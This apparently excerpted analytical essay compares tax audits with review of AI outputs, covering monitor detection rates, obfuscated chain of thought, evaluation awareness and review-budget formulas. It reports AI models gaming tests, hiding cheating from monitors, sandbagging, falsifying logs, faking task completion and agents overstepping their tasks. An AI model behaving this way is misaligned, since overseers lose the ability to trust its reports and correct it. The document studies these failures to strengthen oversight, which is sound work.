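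### What training does in place of a fine

The model gains no money from a bad output and pays no fine for one. Its behavior comes largely from training. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more frequent.

A penalty can enter this process through the score. Suppose an attempt that appears to succeed scores 1, a failed attempt scores 0, and an attempt that a monitor flags as cheating scores −1. (A monitor is software, often another AI model, that looks for misconduct.) If the monitor catches cheating with probability q, the average score for cheating is

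(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, its average score is s. Training therefore favors cheating whenever

1 − 2q > s

On a hard task where s is 20 percent, the monitor must catch more than 40 percent of cheating. The bet is the same as the taxpayer's, with a fine equal to the gain and some reward for honesty.

Owners of Uruguayan firms reacted about as strongly to a 2 percent risk of an audit as to a 25 percent risk, but training averages over thousands of attempts, so small differences in q can add up. Training also favors the kinds of cheating that score highest. Suppose the model cheats in two ways equally often, and the monitor catches 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other. It catches 50 percent overall, so cheating scores zero on average. But the first kind averages −0.8 and the second 0.8, so training will make the second more common. The detection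 rate that matters is therefore the one for the kind of cheating the monitor catches least often.

Training can only reinforce behavior that the model shows at least occasionally, so a blind spot in the review does no harm if none of the model's attempts ever reach it.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a model being trained to solve programming problems, with automatic tests grading its work. The model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before acting. It learned ways to pass the tests without solving the problems, and it often stated in its reasoning that it intended to do so.

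The researchers had a second, weaker model look for the cheating. This monitor caught about 60 percent of the two main kinds of cheating when it saw only the first model's actions, and about 95 percent when it could also read that model's reasoning.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that an attempt lost points if the reasoning revealed cheating. Cheating that the monitor could recognize almost disappeared, but the model still cheated in a substantial share of attempts and no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. Judging the penalty only by the cheating the monitor caught would have made it look successful, just as counting only the hake on open display would have misled fisheries inspectors in Chile.

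Baker and colleagues recommended that developers not put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, even if they have to tolerate some visible misconduct. That is good advice for keeping the reasoning useful as evidence, but it isn't sufficient. Drori and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalizing only the final output can also make the reasoning less revealing.

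Later work at OpenAI suggests that a model can come to reason about oversight even if nobody trains it against a monitor. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stage in the training of the model o3 that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common during this stage, in tests of both ability and conduct. The share of conduct tests that the model's reasoning identified as tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since metagaming also increased where the length stayed about the same.

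Misconduct did not rise with metagaming in every test. When the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, metagaming increased, but the rate of misconduct ended up about where it had started.

The comparison between the end of that stage and the finished model is harder to interpret:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
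| Falsifying a log to hide a breached limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Answering badly on purpose, when a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the log test, both figures fell almost to zero after the later training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest about logs or learned not to write down its thoughts about who checks them. In the last test, both figures rose.

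#### What reviewers see after each round of training

The same uncertainty arises if a provider trains its model on what human reviewers find. A tax office that discovers a new kind of error changes its filter. A provider can do that too, but it can also change the model under review.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 faulty outputs in a million, and reviewers would recognize 800 of them. The provider draws a random sample, trains the model on the recognizable faults and draws another sample from the next million outputs. If training removed all 800, 200 faults remain that reviewers can't recognize. If training removed only 400 and made the other 400 too hard for reviewers to recognize, 600 remain. In both cases the reviewers find nothing, because their detection rate has dropped from 80 percent to zero, and the estimated number of faults also drops to zero.

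Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a related concern about developers who turn misconduct caught in real use into new tests, then improve the model until it passes them. Doing this often enough could favor misconduct that escapes detection. Providers can guard against this by keeping some criteria, reviewers and kinds of evidence out of training. A second team could then find faults that training had only disguised, provided it used different evidence from the first team, because teams that rely on the same plausible explanations are equally easy to fool.

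The written reasoning may become less useful even without such pressure, because a monitor that reads it can catch only what the model writes down, and models can now do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to AISI figures reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

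Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

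### What one copy learned, all copies know

When the threshold for reviewing tax returns leaks, some taxpayers never hear of it, and many who do still won't lie. Copies of an AI model don't differ in this way, because they all have the same parameters. A provider may run thousands of them at once, so if training has taught the model that a certain kind of fault passes review, the lesson applies in every conversation where that kind of fault can arise.

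Suppose a model produces a million outputs a day, and 2 percent of them involve a task on which it can fake success. If training has made it fake success in 80 percent of those cases, it gives users 16,000 faked results a day from the first day after release, spreading the trick faster than any tax adviser could.

Uniformity also makes such a fault easier to find. A random draw of 1,000 outputs would contain about 20 of these tasks and 16 faked results, so a reviewer who can recognize them will notice the pattern within a day. Once the provider has a correction that works, it can replace every copy with the corrected model. A tax office can't do the same, because persuading one employee to report her commute honestly doesn't change how the other 21 million report theirs.

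The dangerous faults are therefore those that the reviewers can't recognize and those that arise too rarely for a sample to catch. Reviewers will miss more of the first kind if the provider uses a copy of the model, or a closely related model, to review the model's outputs. Two copies of a model will probably overlook many of the same things, so using one as a second reader for the other would make the estimated detection rate much too high.

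Copies of a model working at the same time can also try to discover the criteria. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

### How models behave when they expect a check

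A taxpayer who knows that an official will examine her return has a reason to prepare it more carefully. AI models show something similar, and they now very often expect a check during tests. In 96 percent of AISI's test runs before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching.

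Anthropic tried to measure a narrower thing, how often such awareness affects what the model does. For the system card of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In all, 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the card gives almost no information on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because someone who reads that the model misbehaved rarely in the audits needs to know how to adjust that rate for real use,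 and can't work that out from a count of affected transcripts.

Outsiders also cannot rely on what a model writes to tell whether it has recognized a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests and grading but did not always state it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

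#### Better in tests, or worse?

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they expect a check. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment on newer models. The experiment used a task built to tempt models into cheating, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and tested only one added line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding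 is more credible because Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of such tasks, yet on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, it cheated too.

If a model really behaved this way, tests could badly understate how often it cheats. At the two rates for Fable 5.2, a model that expected a check in 96 percent of test runs but only 1 percent of real ones would cheat in about 8 percent of test runs (0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34) and almost 34 percent of real ones.

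However, in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern. All six models they studied, working as agents, dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. When the researchers told it what the evaluation was for, it did much better if the stated purpose was right and much worse if it was wrong.

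The two sets of results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentions a benchmark for behavior, so it also gives a clue to what the benchmark rewards. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can behave well just for the test, while one that wrongly concludes that the test rewards finishing the job above all else will ignore a warning. Similarly, some high earners in Minnesota may have reported less income after the state announced an audit because they expected to negotiate. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so a provider can't correct the result simply by assuming that real behavior is somewhat worse.

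### Drawing the case after the model has answered

One objection to random review of AI outputs is that a provider can learn about the other cases from it only if the model can't distinguish the cases that will be reviewed. If the model can recognize them, it can handle only those cases properly, and the sample will mislead the provider about the rest.

The objection is sound when reviewers write the cases themselves. It doesn't apply to outputs that the provider draws from real use afterwards. A user sends a request, the model answers, the provider stores the exchange, and only later does a random number decide whether a reviewer reads it. The number doesn't exist when the model answers, so nothing in the answer can depend on it:

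P(fault | drawn) = P(fault | not drawn)

This holds however clever the model is and however much it knows about the method. A provider can therefore tell everyone, including the model, that it reviews one output in a thousand, just as a tax office can publish its odds if it holds the draw after the filing deadline.

Research on simulated releases provides indirect evidence that real conversations give models few cues. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI sampled turns uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They kept each conversation up to the user's message and had a new model write the next answer. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only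 about 3 in 10,000 of the ChatGPT answers they sampled from real use. Both findings rely largely on what models write, so models could suspect a test more often than they reveal.

A replay only imitates real use, so predictions based on it can be wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a form of gaming called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect imitation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A provider that reviews finished cases after release avoids this problem because it reads what the model actually did.

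#### Monitoring in general

A random draw doesn't stop a model from expecting that someone may be watching at any time. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests of this kind, considers that acceptable as long as models can't tell tests from real use. Tax audits offer some support for his view. Owners of Uruguayan firms greatly overestimated their risk of an audit, and this did the tax office no harm.

But good behavior might then depend on the expectation of review. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working where data retention is sensitive, which might conclude that nobody logs its actions there and behave worse. The random draw measures behavior under the conditions in which the provider drew the cases, so a low fault rate does not show how the model would behave if the provider stopped monitoring.

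The gap is most serious if the settings that suggest privacy to the model are also the ones that the provider leaves out of the draw. Williams and colleagues excluded from their study temporary chats, business customers' conversations and those of everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. There are good reasons to respect such choices, but no weighting can make up for conversations that can't be drawn. Suppose 90 percent of conversations are in the draw and 0.1 percent of these contain a fault, compared with 1 percent of the excluded conversations. The provider would estimate a fault rate of 0.1 percent, but the true rate would be 0.19 percent, and more than half of the faults would be in conversations that nobody can review.

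Providers could narrow this gap by asking some of the excluded customers to review a random sample of their own conversations and report only the totals. Customers' reviewers may be less skilled than the providers', but even rough totals would show whether the excluded conversations are very different from the rest.

### Harm that comes before the review

Random review after the fact can find a mistake too late to fix it, which is less of a problem in tax than with AI agents. If an official misses an inflated deduction in May and finds it in October, the office can usually still collect the money. But if an AI agent deletes a company's only copy of its records in May, a review in October cannot recover them.

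Suppose agents take 50,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is seriously wrong, and a provider randomly selects 2 percent of all actions for review a week later. The agents make five serious mistakes a day, and each has a one-in-fifty chance of being selected. On average, the provider selects the first one after ten days, when the agents have already made 50. They make another 35 in the week before a reviewer reads it. Even with a perfect reviewer, about 85 serious mistakes happen before anyone learns of the problem. Random review can shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent any mistakes on the first day.

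In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what AISI changed before resuming most of those tests, including monitoring while a test is running and tighter limits on internet access.

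Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. A provider needs to check an irreversible action before it takes effect, but this immediately reveals whether the action was blocked. A user whose request is blocked can try another wording, and if developers make the block part of the reward, training can teach the model to avoid the block without avoiding the harm. A provider that wants to stop the worst actions in time therefore has to accept that users and models will gradually learn how this part of its filter works.

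## Dividing a review budget for AI outputs

A provider whose AI system produces a million outputs a day has to choose the few thousand that people will read. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a fair amount about how they make this choice. Their most detailed figures are on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on someone's computer.

### How outputs reach people now

Until recently, the usual safeguard for a coding agent was a prompt asking the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure isn't alarming by itself. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval, and many have stopped reading the prompts. About 62 percent have at some point switched the prompts off or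 clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

To find out how well people check commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They had less at stake than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in a result that favored its replacement for the prompts. Neither point explains why the testers stopped fewer commands as sessions went on.

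The replacement, auto mode, is a classifier that checks each action before it runs. It blocked 89 percent of the same commands. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. The approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the system. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.

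| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

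OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a second AI agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the denied cases, so only three reached a user, who would have faced 720 prompts without the reviewing agent. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewing agent denied 90.3 percent of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's wishes.

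Trębacz and colleagues do not describe routinely sampling at random from the 9,997 actions that no person saw. OpenAI tracks the system's performance and has testers attack it, but an error that both the sandbox and the reviewing agent let through could go unnoticed for a long time.

Most chatbot conversations that reach human reviewers have been flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations and accounts, trained staff assess them in context, and a limited subset gets a deeper investigation. User reports can also lead to review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*.

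For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded, but this is not the rate of wrongful bans, because 95 percent of the banned users never appealed. Appeals also give no information about accounts that the filter should have flagged but didn't.

Companies also monitor their own employees' coding agents after the agents have acted. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's commentary on the company's document, roughly half of the text from such agents passes through one of the monitors at some point. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers manually review about 50 agent runs a week.

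OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why this is useful. Limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions.

Less is known about agents that customers build themselves. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls, the individual actions that an agent takes. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, so people seem to check less where mistakes are probably harder to spot. These are rough estimates because staff could not inspect the underlying data.

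### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Most chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk unless someone uses them in one of these ways.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

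- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A stricter rule for remote biometric identification requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

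None of this applies yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

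Article 14 does not specify how many outputs people must see or how to choose them. A provider could arguably comply while its staff read only flagged cases, which German tax law would not allow. But staff cannot easily watch for anomalies if they never look at unflagged outputs, so a random sample would be good evidence of compliance. This is an inference from the wording, and no court has yet ruled on it.

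### 10,000 reviews a day

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day and people can review 10,000. The filter flags 10,000, so every random review of an unflagged output means skipping a flagged one. A new version of the model introduces a fault that the filter never flags. This blind spot affects 1 in every 10,000 unflagged outputs, or about 99 a day. Reviewers detect half of the faults in the outputs they read, and 5 percent of the flagged outputs they skip contain a fault.

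With R random reviews a day, reviewers find on average

R × 1/10,000 × 1/2

cases of the new fault, so the first find takes 20,000 / R days on average.

| Random reviews a day | Average wait for the first find | Faulty outputs by then | Finds given up among flagged cases, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 days | 9,900 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 days | 1,980 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 4 days | 396 | 125 |

Reviewers who check 1,000 randomly selected outputs a day still have about a 5 percent chance of finding nothing after 60 days.

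Going from 200 to 1,000 loses 20 finds a day among flagged cases and gains only one every 25 days among the others. The change may still be worthwhile, because a flagged case usually contains a kind of fault the filter already detects, while the first find of a new fault lets the provider correct the model and prevent 99 faulty outputs a day.

If the provider corrects the model right after the first find, the extra 800 random reviews prevent about 7,900 faulty outputs per blind spot. They also reduce finds by 20 a day, so if a prevented fault counts the same as a found one, they are worthwhile when a blind spot like this appears at least once every 13 months or so. Increasing random reviews from 1,000 to 5,000 prevents another 1,600 faulty outputs per blind spot but reduces finds by another 100 a day, so it is worthwhile only if new blind spots appear at least every 16 days or so.

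There is a formula for the best number. Let N be the number of unflagged outputs a day, d the reviewer detection rate, q the share of faults in the flagged cases given up, and T the average number of days between new blind spots. The daily loss is then

q × d × R + N / (d × R × T)

The first term is the finds given up, and the second is the faulty outputs that slip through before a first find, spread over T days. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

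R = (1/d) × √(N / (q × T))

The best number of random reviews is about 890 a day if a new blind spot appears every 100 days, 1,600 if one appears every month, and 470 if one appears every year. The number depends on the square root of this interval, T, so a provider that misjudges T by a factor of four is off by only a factor of two. Since a new version of a model can bring new blind spots, and the leading providers released several versions in 2026, about 1,000 reviews a day seems reasonable for this example and 5,000 seems excessive.

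### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from 1,000 random reviews a day and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Average wait until the provider acts | Faulty outputs by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 1,980 |
| Fault in 1 of 1,000 unflagged outputs | 2 days | 1,980 |
| Fault in 1 of 100,000 unflagged outputs | 200 days | 1,980 |
| Reviewers detect 90% | 11 days | 1,100 |
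| Reviewers detect 10% | 100 days | 9,900 |
| Provider acts only after three finds | 60 days | 5,940 |
| Ten times as many outputs, same number of reviews and flags | 20 days | about 20,000 |

A fault's frequency has the largest effect on how long it takes reviewers to find it, but no effect on the average number of faulty outputs that occur before they do. Reviewers read one unflagged output in 990 and detect half of the faults in what they read, so on average they find one fault for every 1,980 that occur. A rarer fault takes longer to occur 1,980 times, but that is still too many if each faulty output could kill someone.

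The reviewer detection rate matters most, because it changes both columns and providers know little about it. At the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers managed, reviewers would take about 74 days to find their first faulty output, and more than 7,000 faulty outputs would come before it. Full-time reviewers should detect a larger share than developers who want to get on with their work. But German tax officials mostly did not examine random cases in full, though they too were supposed to.

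The 5 percent fault rate affects only how many finds are lost by sending more random cases to review. Going from 200 to 1,000 random reviews loses 4 finds a day if the rate is 1 percent and 80 if it is 20 percent. The relevant rate is the one among the flagged cases that reviewers give up, which should be below the average for flagged cases if the provider drops the least suspicious ones first.

Random reviews may also take longer, since they are full examinations. If they take three times as long as reviews of flagged cases, 800 more random reviews displace 2,400 flagged ones and reduce finds by 60 a day. The extra random reviews would then be worthwhile only if a new blind spot appeared about every four months.

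### Where a uniform draw isn't enough

A random review after the fact can't undo an irreversible action, so someone or something has to check such actions before they take effect. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. If the same share of the million daily outputs were irreversible, having people check all 8,000 would use 80 percent of the budget.

An AI can check actions before people do. If it stopped 1 percent of the 8,000 actions each day, about the share that OpenAI's reviewing agent denied, people would have to read only 80. But if 8 of the 8,000 were dangerous and the AI missed a tenth of them, as OpenAI's agent did in synthetic tests, nearly one dangerous action a day would go ahead.

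Where that is too many, a person who knows the situation has to approve the action. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. The decline from 17 to 5 percent within a session is a good reason to ask users rarely. Users often reject plans, which suggests they may also pay more attention to a few large decisions, though they may reject a plan simply because they would do it differently.

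High stakes also justify a higher rate of random review. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged outputs each day concern medication, and a blind spot affects 1 in 10,000 of them and no other outputs. If the provider draws 1,000 outputs a day uniformly, about 20 will concern medication, and reviewers will take 990 days on average to find the first fault. If it instead draws 500 from the medication cases and 500 from everything else, they will take 40 days. A fault equally common among the other outputs would also take 40 days to find, instead of 20. The provider can still get an unbiased estimate of the overall fault rate by weighting the cases.

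### Keeping the results usable

Some results from random reviews have to stay out of the model's training so that they can still measure its faults. Training can hide faults instead of removing them, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with a monitor.

One way to divide the budget is to give a fifth of the randomly selected cases to a separate team that uses different evidence and whose findings are never used in training. When the main team finds a new fault, engineers can search the stored outputs for more examples and train the AI on those. If the rate of faults found by the main team then falls but the rate found by the separate team doesn't, training has probably disguised faults instead of removing them.

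With 200 cases a day, this works only for common faults. If 1 percent of unflagged outputs contain some fault and the separate team detects half, it finds about one a day, so it would take weeks to notice even a large difference. The team may also find a fault so harmful that the provider must fix it at once, and the provider's measure of that fault is then no longer independent of training. This arrangement is an inference from the experiments on monitors, which didn't test it.

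Planted cases show whether reviewers are paying attention. If 100 were added each day, reviewers would find 2.5 fewer real faults a day, but after a month the detection rate for the planted kinds of fault would be known to within about 2 percentage points. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI, a research organization for AI governance, asks companies to report two numbers: the share of planted transcripts that their monitoring sends to people, and the share of those that the people escalate. If the monitoring sends on 80 percent and people escalate half of these, the system catches 40 percent, and better reviewers would help more than a better filter.

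GovAI also says that real incidents are a poor substitute. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but that is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

With these rules, the 10,000 daily reviews might be divided like this:

| Reviews | Cases |
|---|---|
| 100 | Irreversible actions that an AI check has stopped |
| 500 | Random draw from unflagged medication cases |
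| 500 | Random draw from all other unflagged outputs |
| 100 | Planted cases |
| 8,800 | Flagged cases, highest risk scores first |

### An AI as the first reader

An AI model could read all 990,000 unflagged outputs, which people can't. Suppose it did as well as the two stages of Anthropic's classifier together did on real actions, flagging 0.4 percent of sound outputs by mistake and missing 17 percent of faults. It would flag about 4,000 sound outputs and 82 faulty ones a day. Reviewers could read a random tenth of these, which would contain about eight faults, and find four of them, so they would probably discover the blind spot on the first day instead of the twentieth. With the first stage alone, there would be 84,000 false alarms a day, and reading even a tenth of them would take up most of the review budget. The classifier's error rates come from a different task, so this calculation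 shows only how much an AI reader could help if it can recognize the fault.

The main objection is that the AI reader may not be able to catch the faulty outputs. If it has the same blind spot as the model it checks, it will pass all 99 of them every day, however much it reads.

There is good evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across many models, and the effect was stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Buying the reader from another company should therefore help, but perhaps less each year as models improve.

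Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models at scoring work against written criteria. Both tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other improved the results only slightly.

OpenAI has been able to observe this problem in practice because its automatic code reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, which writes much of the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Developers changed their code after 46 percent of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent of its comments on changes written by people. In a test on known bugs,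 the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in code written by people.

Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far. That may be right for the bugs they could count, but the test included only problems that people had already identified, so it could not measure how many bugs Codex, the reviewer and people had all missed.

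Some blind spots come from what the AI reader is shown, and these are easier to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studies how an AI judge's errors depend on this. For example, a judge that never sees the documents an answer is based on can't tell whether the answer misrepresents them. But more information can also hurt. Anthropic's classifier got worse at stopping overreaching actions when it was also shown the agent's own messages and the results of the agent's actions. Facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public, seem more useful. After Anthropic added them, the miss rate in a set of simulated attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

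The objection is a weaker argument for going back to people alone. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of these, or 5 percent. They stopped about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode also blocked. The testers were therefore even worse than usual at catching what auto mode missed, though they were clicking through prompts and weren't reviewers with time to investigate.

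A provider that uses an AI as first reader should therefore still have people read a random sample of the outputs the AI passes, without telling them the AI's verdict. The time the AI saves can go to this work. If the AI can safely dismiss 2,000 flagged cases a day as false alarms, reviewers could read 3,000 randomly chosen cases a day instead of 1,000. For a type of error that the AI reader also misses, the average wait before one appears in the random sample would then fall from 20 days to about a week.
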